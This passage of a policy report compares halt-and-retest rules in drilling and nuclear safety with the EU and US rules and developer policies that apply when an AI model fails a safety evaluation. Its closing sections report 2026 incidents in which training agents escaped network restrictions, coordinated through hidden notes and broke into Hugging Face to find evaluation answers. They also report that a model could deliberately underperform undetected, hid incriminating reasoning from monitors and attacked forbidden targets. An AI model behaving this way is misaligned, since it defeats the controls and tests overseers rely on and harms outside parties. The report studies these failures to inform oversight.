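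Prosecutors later dropped the remaining manslaughter charges, and Vidrine pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour under the Clean Water Act, the Associated Press (2016) reported. Kaluza went to trial on one such charge, which carried up to a year in prison. His lawyer argued that he was on the rig only temporarily and had left decisions to more experienced people, according to *Jury Returns Not Guilty Verdict in BP Spill Case*. The lawyer also blamed BP and the rig's owner for years of postponed maintenance. In February 2016 the jury acquitted Kaluza in less than two hours. He was the last defendant in the criminal cases over the spill, and Insurance Journal noted that prosecutors had lost their last chance to jail anyone for it.

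These outcomes leave open whether the law can punish individuals for a misjudgement. The seaman's manslaughter charges failed because the statute did not cover the two men's jobs, before any jury could consider what they had done. The statute clearly covered the captain in Boylan. Kaluza's acquittal is stronger evidence that the law cannot punish a misjudgement, but juries do not give reasons, and this one may have believed that others had made the decision.

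The case illustrates why such prosecutions are hard. Several people discussed the readings and accepted the same bad explanation. A criminal jury must decide whether one person is guilty beyond reasonable doubt, and cannot divide the fault by percentage, as a judge in a civil case can between companies. The men also had no written criterion for accepting a test result, and convicting them would not have corrected that.

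It is also unclear how much the threat of prison would improve such decisions. Someone who believes that a test has passed doesn't expect to be prosecuted for saying so. The threat might still make people slower to accept a convenient explanation, especially if they would have to defend it later. But a supervisor was already risking his own life by misreading the test, so the threat of a year in prison would probably have added little deterrence.

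### Falsified pressure tests

While the Deepwater Horizon was drilling the Macondo well, workers on Helmerich & Payne International Drilling Company's Rig 206, also in the Gulf, were faking pressure tests. The rig's whole blowout preventer system, including the choke manifold (a set of pipes and valves that controls flow from the well), had to pass its pressure test before drilling could continue.

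According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Louisiana (*Helmerich & Payne International Drilling Company Sentenced To $6.4 Million Criminal Penalty*), five employees deliberately skipped testing valves that they knew or believed would leak, on six occasions between January and late May 2010. They closed other valves behind the suspect ones to hold the pressure, so the chart recorded a pass. They then gave the false charts to inspectors. Their aim was to save the company downtime and repair costs.

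The company pleaded guilty to knowingly making and delivering false writings, which the SEC's *Waiver Request of Ineligible Issuer Status under Rule 405* (2015) records as a misdemeanour. The court entered its judgment on 8 November 2013. Because the offence was falsifying the charts, prosecutors did not need to prove that the valves had endangered anyone, or that a reasonable driller would have read the charts differently.

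The $6.4 million penalty is about $1.1 million for each occasion. If such a fraud had a one in ten chance of being discovered (an invented figure), a company that cared only about money would expect each one to cost about $107,000. It would then gain by faking a test whenever that saved more than $107,000 in rig time. The sentence partly addressed this by putting the company on probation for three years, during which it had to bring in outside inspectors and review how its drilling contracts dealt with downtime.

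Halliburton's punishment for destroying evidence was lighter still. After the blowout, it destroyed computer simulations of its cement job, and investigators could not recover the originals, according to the Department of Justice. Insurance Journal's *Halliburton Pleads Guilty to Destroying Gulf Oil Spill Evidence* (2013) reported that the company agreed to plead guilty, pay the maximum fine of $200,000 and serve three years' probation. Halliburton also voluntarily paid $55 million to a conservation foundation. Transocean's criminal fine for negligence was 2,000 times as large as Halliburton's fine, so the law does not always punish companies more heavily for concealment than for carelessness.

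### Deliberate misconduct at a nuclear plant

In 1991, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a rule to warn individuals in the nuclear industry, whether or not they held an NRC licence, that the agency could act against them personally. The rule, *§ 50.5 Deliberate misconduct* in the Code of Federal Regulations, applies to a plant's employees and contractors as well as to the company. It forbids deliberate misconduct that puts a plant in violation of its licence or the NRC's rules, or would have done so if nobody had detected it. It also forbids knowingly submitting information that is incomplete or inaccurate in a way that matters to the NRC, even if only to an employer.

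The rule covers only intentional misconduct that the person knows would cause a violation or breaks a requirement such as a company procedure. An engineer who misreads a gauge by mistake has not broken the rule, even if the mistake was careless.

The NRC applied the rule to Daniel Wilson, the chemistry manager at the Indian Point plant in New York. Indian Point tested the diesel fuel for its emergency generators about every three months. If the fuel contained too many particles, the plant had seven days to correct the problem if the fuel was in a generator's storage tank, or 30 days if it was in the reserve tank. If the plant missed the deadline for the reserve tank, it had to declare all the generators inoperable and shut down both reactors.

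Samples from the reserve tank exceeded the limit in June and December 2011, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *In the Matter of Daniel Wilson* (2014). Nobody told the plant's operators or took another sample. Colleagues preparing for an NRC inspection noticed this early in 2012 and asked the chemistry department about it. Three days later, Wilson entered two passing results in the database, backdated to fall within the 30 days. The next day, he invented a passing result for a different tank.

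Wilson told investigators that he thought the original results were wrong. Staff had taken the samples from the bottom of the tank, where sediment can collect, and shipped them in a tin-coated can that could contaminate them. Newer industry guidance recommended against both practices. He wanted time to prove this and did not want the plant to shut down for what he believed was a false alarm.

Wilson may have been right that a shutdown was unnecessary. An NRC spokesman said that the generators would have worked with the contaminated fuel (Dunne, 2013, *Former Indian Point Supervisor Is Charged*). But Wilson could have tested his theory by taking a proper sample. He invented one instead, so nobody else could judge whether the first result was a false alarm. The NRC objected that he had decided for himself whether a limit was valid and had ignored the action the limit required.

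The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) banned Wilson from its licensees' nuclear work for a year. A federal judge sentenced him to 18 months' probation and a $500 fine, according to *Former Indian Point Supervisor Sentenced In White Plains Federal Court*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. The NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees* also records a violation by the plant's operator. Citing the operator too seems reasonable, since the unreported failures had gone unnoticed for months before Wilson falsified anything.

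### Getting failures reported

Records make lies easier to catch. Wilson's colleagues found the problem because the database showed failed samples with no matching reports. After inventing results, Wilson also had to invent an explanation for the missing paperwork. Records are less useful when the same people run the test and produce the chart, as on Rig 206, so an independent inspector sometimes needs to watch the test.

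A duty to notify the regulator involves someone who loses no money from a halt. Companies that run nuclear plants must report any operation that their technical specifications prohibit. But a company can report only what its employees tell it, and Wilson's false entries kept his employer from reporting the violation. This is a good reason for section 50.5 to cover lies to an employer as well as lies to the NRC.

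Stop-work authority lets someone act before there is anything to report. Transocean's crew had this authority on the night of the Deepwater Horizon blowout, and the District Court found that BP could not have forced the crew to continue. 30 CFR 250.1930 has since required stop-work authority offshore.

This authority probably helps most when one person sees a danger that others miss. It would have helped less at Macondo, where the crew had accepted the bladder effect and so saw no imminent danger. A worker with doubts would have had to contradict two BP supervisors and his own boss. Even if he had stopped the job, the person in charge could have restarted it without a new test.

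Workers also need protection if they report a problem. Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule 10 CFR 50.7 forbid nuclear employers to punish people for raising safety concerns. The Niagara Mohawk power company fired a safety engineer from its Nine Mile Point plant in February 1994. According to the NRC, a Labor Department judge found in March 1996 that this was unlawful retaliation. Colleagues who see someone lose a job and wait two years for a ruling may decide to keep quiet.

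Helmerich & Payne's executives did well to tell the leaseholder about the false charts within 24 hours of learning of them, and to ask it to inform the regulator. But the company demoted the employee who had reported the fraud. Some punishment was defensible because he had taken part in it, and the other four employees involved lost their jobs. Still, his demotion could lead anyone in his position to conclude that saying nothing was safer.

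### Does heavy liability discourage people from declaring a failure?

A company that admits a failure creates evidence that its opponents can use in court. In the Houston call, for example, Vidrine sensibly discussed the test with an engineer on shore, and the call later helped Barbier to find that BP had been reckless. A company might learn from this to discourage such calls. BP also left the call out of its published report, which suggests that liability may make it harder to learn from an accident.

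The call hurt BP only because nobody acted on it, which weakens this objection. If Vidrine had stopped the pumps and repeated the test, the call would have been evidence of good judgement, and the blowout probably would not have happened. Avoiding advice would not have protected BP either, since a person can be reckless by ignoring facts that he has reason to know. Barbier faulted Hafle for not finding out more.

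The usual reply is to protect people who report failures and punish those who hide them. Some rules for coal mines and water supplies already work this way, penalising operators for not responding to a bad result but not for the result itself.

But protection from penalties does not remove the cost of the halt itself. The workers on Rig 206 wanted to avoid downtime, and Wilson wanted to avoid a shutdown. None of them appears to have feared punishment for the failure itself, so an amnesty for failed tests would have done little to change their minds. Allowing more time for harmless faults might help, and so might contracts that keep a drilling company from losing money when it stops for repairs. The penalty for concealment must also be large enough, and detection likely enough, to outweigh what a company saves by cheating, and Halliburton's $200,000 fine was clearly too small.

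Protecting people who report failures and punishing those who lie about them would also have done little to prevent the misreading at Macondo, because the crew had convinced itself that there was no failure. Heavy liability for gross negligence gives companies a reason to prevent that kind of mistake, for example by writing clear test criteria and requiring a second opinion. Requiring operators to contact the regulator at the first sign of failure would address the problem more directly, but only if early reports carried no penalty, even for false alarms.

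## What must an AI developer do when a model fails a safety evaluation?

Mainly, an AI developer must follow the policy it wrote for itself. As of December 2026, neither the EU's AI Act nor the US state laws on frontier AI require a developer to stop merely because a model has failed an evaluation. The EU's code of practice comes closest to requiring this. A developer that signs it may not proceed with a model until the developer itself judges the risks acceptable, but signing is voluntary. The European Commission can also demand that a developer withdraw or recall a model, and a bill in Congress would create a similar power in the US.

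### The EU's code of practice

According to CSET's summary, Article 55(1) of the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A provider that finds a dangerous capability must therefore reduce the risk, but the article does not require it to stop in the meantime.

Under Measure 4.2 of the Safety and Security chapter of the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), a company that has signed the code may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. (The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies.) If the risks are not acceptable, or the company can foresee that they soon won't be, then before proceeding it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary" and add safety or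 security measures. It must then identify and analyse the risks again and decide whether they are acceptable.

This is a halt-and-retest rule, and it is stricter than the offshore rules in two ways. A signatory must act even when it only expects a failure, whereas the rule for negative pressure tests applies only after a bad reading. The retest also covers the whole risk assessment, not just the affected component. But the code lets a company reuse any parts of its earlier assessment that are "still appropriate", so a company that believes its fix was narrow may repeat only a few tests.

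The company also writes the acceptance criterion. For the main risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. It must describe the safeguards each tier would require and justify why the remaining risk would be acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin, for example in case its testers did not bring out everything the model can do, or users find a way round the safeguards.

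Reaching a tier is therefore different from failing. Suppose a company's framework puts models that can guide a novice through a dangerous biology procedure in tier 2, and requires a filter on requests for such guidance. A new model reaches tier 2, and a tester gets past the filter. The company must hold the model back, repair the filter and reassess the risk. If it then finds the risk acceptable, it may release the model, even though the model is as capable as before.

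An offshore operator also proposes its own criteria, but BSEE, the offshore regulator, must approve them and any later change. A signatory only has to send the AI Office its framework, and each update, within five business days of confirming it. After a failed evaluation, the signatory could redefine the tier, as long as it records the reason in a changelog and the framework remains "state-of-the-art". That requirement gives the AI Office some basis for objecting if the company obviously weakens its framework, but only after the change has been made.

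The company also decides for itself whether to release the model. It must normally give the AI Office a report justifying its decision by the time of release, but it doesn't have to wait for an answer. If the company sends an interim report and the office believes it is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, so the public may be using the model for three weeks before officials see the complete evidence.

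The code does not limit how often a company may repeat a failed evaluation, or require it to find the cause of the failure. It does make it harder for a company to hide that it retested a model until it passed. In its report, the company must include all evaluation results relevant to the risks, explain how the testers ran and scored the evaluations, and give at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The office can ask for more examples. An official who reads about three failures followed by a pass can at least ask what changed. The drug regulator goes further and tells firms how to treat such a sequence.

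Some of the code's provisions also address the problem of companies assessing the safety of their own models. A company can satisfy the code's rules on responsibility partly by having an executive who does not also run research or product development monitor risk management. The code also provides for independent external evaluators, with exceptions. Signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This may encourage some companies to report early, although it doesn't protect them from the commercial cost of a halt.

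Even after a model passes, the code requires the company to update its report if a change materially affects what the model can do. Such changes include further training, new tools or access to more computing power. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must complete a new assessment before releasing the changed version. It must also normally update the report on its most capable models every six months. The drilling rules similarly require a blowout preventer to keep passing tests while it remains in service.

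A developer can avoid Measure 4.2 by not signing the Code of Practice. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers may demonstrate compliance with the Act by other appropriate methods. Signing the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance either.

### What the Commission can demand

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to inspect models and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its power to stop a model comes from *Article 93* (European Commission), which lets it ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where "necessary and appropriate". It may also ask for mitigation measures if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk.

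The article requires an evaluation before the Commission can ask for mitigations on this ground, but does not expressly require one before it asks for a recall, which is odd because a recall is the harsher measure. In practice, the Commission would probably want an evaluation to support any recall, if only to defend the decision in court.

These are requests under the article, but a provider that ignores one risks a fine. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the provider must have acted intentionally or negligently, and the maximum fine is 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

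The same maximum fine applies to a provider that gives the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Concealing a failed evaluation could therefore cost as much as refusing to withdraw the model. This is much better than what happened after the Deepwater Horizon blowout, when Halliburton's fine for destroying evidence was a tiny fraction of Transocean's fine for negligence.

The Commission would normally begin by sending the provider a request for information. If the answers are insufficient, it can conduct its own evaluation and then request measures. Before requesting measures, it may hold a "structured dialogue", in which the provider can offer to implement mitigations. If the Commission accepts the offer, it can make the commitments binding and close the matter.

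The European Commission sent its first requests for information in August, on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, or on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some covered model safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but one of its vice-presidents reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

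On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier reminded developers that "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents.

Article 93 is more like a mine inspector's withdrawal order than a halt-and-retest rule, because it depends on an official's judgement of danger. It is also limited in practice, because a company can switch off a model on its own servers but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

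### State laws in the US

Three US states have enacted laws that require safety frameworks, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal legislation by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. They must explain how they use assessment results to decide whether to release a model, but the law doesn't dictate what they decide.

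A promise to halt becomes binding in California once a developer puts it in its framework. If the framework requires the developer to withhold a model that fails a certain evaluation, releasing that model breaks the law. But the developer can still release the model if the framework only promises that senior staff will consider the result, and they have done so. This gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks. The penalty for breaching the framework, filing a false report or failing to file a required one is up to $1 million per violation, which a company spending billions on its models might easily accept.

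New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on disclosure and developers' own frameworks. Its maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature first passed barred developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban. "Unreasonable risk" is a much harder criterion to apply than a pressure reading on a gauge.

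Illinois's SB 315 takes the same general approach. ARI objects that none of the state laws guarantees an adequate framework, so a developer can comply fully with a weak one.

### Developers' own promises to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained the clearest promise of this kind, which was that the company would pause if a model reached a capability level for which it lacked the required safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, removed that unconditional pledge. If Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer promises to pause.

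Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would continue and set the pace of development. It also found that evaluations often did not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and doubted that any company could build the strongest safeguards without government help.

This change weakens the promise to pause in a close race, when pausing would hurt the developer most and the promise is most needed. The new condition also makes a competitor's progress part of the acceptance criterion, whereas a driller may not ignore a failed pressure test because a rival's well is ahead of schedule. The same evaluation result could require a halt in March but not in June, only because another company had caught up.

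Anthropic's first argument is still serious for a company acting alone, but it supports binding every developer to the same rule rather than exempting them all. BSEE took a similar view when it required every offshore operator to do calculations that prudent operators already did.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework distinguished two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the "high" level needed adequate safeguards before release. A model at the "critical" level also needed them during development, and OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified what those safeguards must achieve. This is closer to a real halt condition than most developers' policies come. But another clause allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announced the change and kept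 its own protections stronger than the other developer's.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also relies on capability levels. When a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and an internal body must approve it before general release. The decision therefore stays within the company, but an engineer who built the model can't clear it alone, unlike the men in the drill shack, who could clear their own test.

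### Pausing together

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a way for developers to avoid pausing alone. Under this scheme, when a model fails an evaluation for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain research and development and notifies the other developers, which pause related work. The developers then analyse the capability and put precautions in place. They resume only once they have met certain safety thresholds.

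Requiring rivals to stop as well is unusual, since most industrial rules stop only the operator whose test failed. But developers train their models by broadly similar methods, so a dangerous capability in one model is some evidence that a rival's next model will have it too. Similar reasoning explains why a nuclear plant that loses one diesel generator must check whether the others share the fault. A rival may still find it hard to accept a halt caused by an evaluation it did not run.

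Competition law is another difficulty because it generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, and a joint pause could look like such an agreement even if its purpose were safety. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with one another, hire the same auditor and each agree with it to pause, or pause because the law requires it. An explicit agreement between rivals seems the most exposed to an antitrust challenge. A legal requirement largely avoids the problem, since each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its competitors.

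### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, would create federal duties of this kind. In the text of 22 July 2026, its two main parts are a system of frameworks and independent checks, and a power to stop a model in an emergency.

The first part would apply most fully to the largest developers, those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. They would have to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework would have to identify risk thresholds and explain how the company uses assessment results to decide whether to release a model or use it internally. As in California, the company would write its own rules for responding to a failed evaluation, but federal regulations would set minimum requirements.

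A company that significantly changed its framework would have up to 30 days afterwards to publish its reasons. Unless the regulations prevented it, a company whose model failed its own threshold could therefore loosen the threshold and release the model before explaining the change.

An even larger company, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the company was controlling catastrophic risks well enough. The bill defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single qualifying incident. Qualifying incidents include a model providing weapons help that isn't publicly available and a model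 escaping its developer's control.

The company passes if its safeguards ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Unlike in a pressure test, the acceptable level of risk depends on the benefits. A model that greatly speeds up the search for new drugs could pass with a level of risk that would fail a less useful model. This is somewhat reasonable, but estimates of both the benefits and the risks will be very uncertain, and the company has a strong interest in a generous estimate of the benefits.

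If the verifier finds a weakness, it recommends corrective action. The company has 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on it. The company must report to the Commerce Department within 30 days of receiving the original findings. The bill does not automatically stop the model during that month, and it leaves the rules on when corrective action is mandatory to be set by regulation. The department could require a retest by ordering another assessment to check that the company had carried out the corrections.

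The process is much faster if the verifier decides that inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, because the verifier must then refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. This takes the decision to notify the government away from the company, whereas the offshore rule leaves it with the company.

A failed evaluation alone would not have to be reported to the government within 72 hours. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" by that deadline, and one kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls. But the U.S. House of Representatives bill excludes deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out. This prevents a large number of reports about tests that worked as intended, but it also means that officials might learn of a failed behaviour evaluation only from a quarterly summary of risks from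 internal use, or from the report that the developer publishes when it releases the model.

That release report must include the results of the developer's risk assessments. A developer that knowingly misstates them faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues counts as a separate violation. If a court treated an uncorrected report as a continuing violation, leaving it up for 30 days could cost the developer up to $30 million. The bill protects statements made reasonably and in good faith, so an honest misreading would not attract this penalty.

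The second part of the bill would let the Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary view of the evidence. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would require a written finding. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, a technical assessment would have to apply them. These methods would work somewhat like an acceptance criterion, but the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish any.

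It is unclear how bad an evaluation result would have to be for the power to apply. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of harm. A model that fails a capability evaluation and has weak safeguards already presents such a risk on a broad reading, while a narrow reading requires the harm itself to be close. The broad reading would make the power far more useful after a failed evaluation, but developers would surely argue for the narrow one.

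Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation, with each day counted separately. A person who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years. That is a much greater threat than Robert Kaluza, the BP well site leader, faced at his trial. The offence would also be easier to prove, because a prosecutor would need to show that the person defied an order rather than misjudged a test.

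Under the bill, federal officials, including the President, could restrict a model for imminent catastrophic risk only through these orders. ARI claims the Trump administration is already regularly preventing the release of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". If so, developers are facing halts without knowing what result would end them, and the bill would at least require written reasons. The bill would also bar states from enforcing laws that impose new substantive duties on developers for risk disclosure, audits or incident reports, which would probably displace much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

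### ARI's blueprint

ARI wants developers' frameworks to include the stop conditions from the start. Its proposal covers companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each developer would have to explain in its framework how it tests for five groups of risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control, which results require a response, and when it must notify the government.

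Federal standards would set the minimum. A regulator would review them periodically and could never reduce the safety margin. Developers could still revise their frameworks, but they could not fall below the federal minimum after an inconvenient result. Government examiners would test the models directly and inspect the developers' practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises large banks. Private verifiers might help later, if a reliable market for them develops.

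People may disagree about whether a correction has worked. The blueprint suggests that when the adequacy of a safeguard is in dispute, the developer should halt further development or release until the dispute is resolved. The drilling expert's remark after Macondo that a tie goes to the failed test expresses the same principle. The rule would prevent a developer from explaining away an ambiguous result, but it would need to specify whose objections count. If any critic could start a dispute, developers might never finish a model. Limiting that right to government examiners and accredited verifiers would be more workable.

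Senior officials could order an immediate halt in response to dangers that the standards had not anticipated. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the blueprint would let states impose stricter rules. The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

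### How a halt would end

| Source of the halt | Who decides to stop | What allows work to resume |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The developer | The developer finds the risks acceptable after a new assessment |
| Article 93 of the AI Act | The European Commission | The article does not specify |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, under its own framework | Whatever the framework specifies |
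| Coordinated pausing | The developer whose model failed, then its rivals | The developers meet certain safety thresholds |
| FRONTIER Act emergency order | The Secretary of Commerce | The developer meets the order's criteria, the danger passes or the order lapses |
| ARI's emergency order | A senior federal official | The order lapses or a court rejects it |

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed rules for a restart. An emergency order would have to state the criteria for lifting it and describe any correction that would remove the danger. The Secretary would have to lift the order once the developer met those criteria. A developer could apply at any time and get an answer within 14 days, but the Secretary could summarily reject a second application that presented no new facts.

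An order would also normally still apply if the developer changed the model, such as by training it further, compressing it or merging it with another. It would also cover any later model that learned in substantial part from the first one's outputs. Retraining would therefore count as a correction only once the Secretary agreed that it had worked, so the bill places the release authority outside the company.

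But the order could also expire. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A developer may wait ten days before requesting a hearing, and the Secretary may then take 30 days to decide, which leaves five days to issue a final order. The final order would last 90 days, so the first halt could last at most 135 days. To extend it, the Secretary would have to make a new finding of imminent catastrophic risk, based on the facts at that time.

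A reactor that has exceeded a safety limit stays shut until the NRC authorises a restart, however long the operator takes to explain what happened. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the government would have to keep proving that the model is dangerous, and the model could return to use uncorrected if officials missed a deadline or could not repeat their finding. A time limit protects developers from an official who stops a model on weak evidence or for political reasons, but the hearing and the right to apply for release already provide some of that protection without letting an uncorrected model back into use merely because time has passed.

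## What happened when AI developers stopped in 2026?

OpenAI stopped some of its riskiest work several times between July and September 2026, and gave up a model launch it had planned for October. Anthropic also halted some work. OpenAI's halts were expensive, and one of them uncovered previously unknown security flaws. But OpenAI itself decided when each halt began and ended, and it announced one restart three weeks after it happened.

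### The restart that came too early

In May and June, OpenAI was training new research models by reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for completing tasks. Many of the agents in these runs (copies of a model working with software tools) were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they got round both restrictions through Artifactory, a service that let them install software. They left notes for each other in it and used it to send internet requests.

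On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage in Artifactory. OpenAI's security team removed exposed credentials, blocked one of the agents' routes and rebuilt the service, and the company restarted its cybersecurity evaluations. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and had regained internet access. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for answers to the evaluation. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July.

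An internal team had noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how serious these problems were. They repaired the unstable service but did not address the larger fault, that the agents were looking for ways out. The Deepwater Horizon crew made a similar mistake when they fixed a leaking preventer while the cement was still bad. If OpenAI had been required to record the cause of the outage before restarting, someone might have asked why agents were flooding a software library with traffic. The company has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

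### The August training pause

After the attack, OpenAI first stopped its research clusters from running frontier models that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided for each kind of work whether it could resume. It also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed this on 18 August, apparently after the pause had ended.

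OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, as Fortune (2026) also reported. It wanted more evidence that its models behaved as intended. It restarted the run on 28 August, once it had new safety and security requirements in place. OpenAI announced the restart four days later, but did not specify a test result that the training environment had needed to achieve.

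One of the new requirements is close to a proper halt rule. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Doubt therefore counts as a failure, as the drilling expert at the Macondo trial said it should. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models being monitored.

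Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations and its higher-risk training environments from July. A cyber evaluation encourages a model to break into systems, often with some safeguards off, so the test can itself cause harm, as a negative pressure test can. Stopping the evaluations avoids that risk, but the developer then learns less about its model.

### Releasing Astra with a dangerous capability

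OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had a critical cyber capability. The restriction was not a response to the Hugging Face attack, in which Astra had no part. OpenAI reached its conclusion after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, and announced it the next day, 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

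OpenAI's safety framework required the slowdown, but the company informed the White House voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August a "significant number" of Astra workloads still did not meet the stricter security requirements and remained paused. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the secure environments first, which makes sense because it needed that work to end the halt.

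Further tests then confirmed the danger. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra's training data might have included some of the answers, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

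The corrections were safeguards and further training. OpenAI then retested with both old and new jailbreaks. In one set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the forbidden requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. OpenAI relied on other layers of protection to catch the requests Astra didn't refuse, about one in 12.

Another test gave the models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. Sol tried to cheat in 56 per cent of runs under one set of conditions, and Astra never did.

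On 3 September OpenAI released Astra, at first to a limited set of organisations, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. Only a small group of testers initially got its advanced cyber capabilities. This halt followed the sequence of a halt-and-retest rule more closely than OpenAI's others. OpenAI halted after a sign of failure, fuller tests confirmed the failure, and OpenAI then added protections, tested them and published results.

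In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, because it had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected. OpenAI still judged Astra better aligned overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol.

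The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a much less reassuring result when it tested Astra before the release, in simulations where the model could attack the suppliers of other people's software without permission. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs and Sol in 6.3 per cent, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In some runs, Astra attacked even though its instructions prohibited attacking anything not listed as a target.

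Astra therefore looked safer than Sol in OpenAI's cheating test, but less safe in AISI's test. Neither test used OpenAI's normal safeguards, so those can't explain the difference. AISI noted that the models it tested might have realised they were in a simulation. OpenAI had modelled its test on the Hugging Face attack, and had also used lessons from that attack to make Astra safer. A repaired model should do well on the kind of failure that prompted the repair, so AISI's less familiar scenario may have been the harder retest.

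OpenAI also had a commercial reason to release Astra's cyber capabilities to at least some users. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was courting customers who wanted AI to defend their systems, and that it regarded those sales as a critical source of revenue. The decision could still be justified, since defenders need such tools, but OpenAI stood to profit from accepting the risk it was assessing.

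### Eleven days in September

The new controls failed on 20 September. An agent in a training run that was supposed to be offline got through a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. This seems like the sort of breach that the 30-minute rule was meant to cover. If so, the staff took far longer to stop the run than the rule allowed.

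OpenAI then paused training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models. On 25 September it announced the pause and said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, but did not announce this until 23 October.

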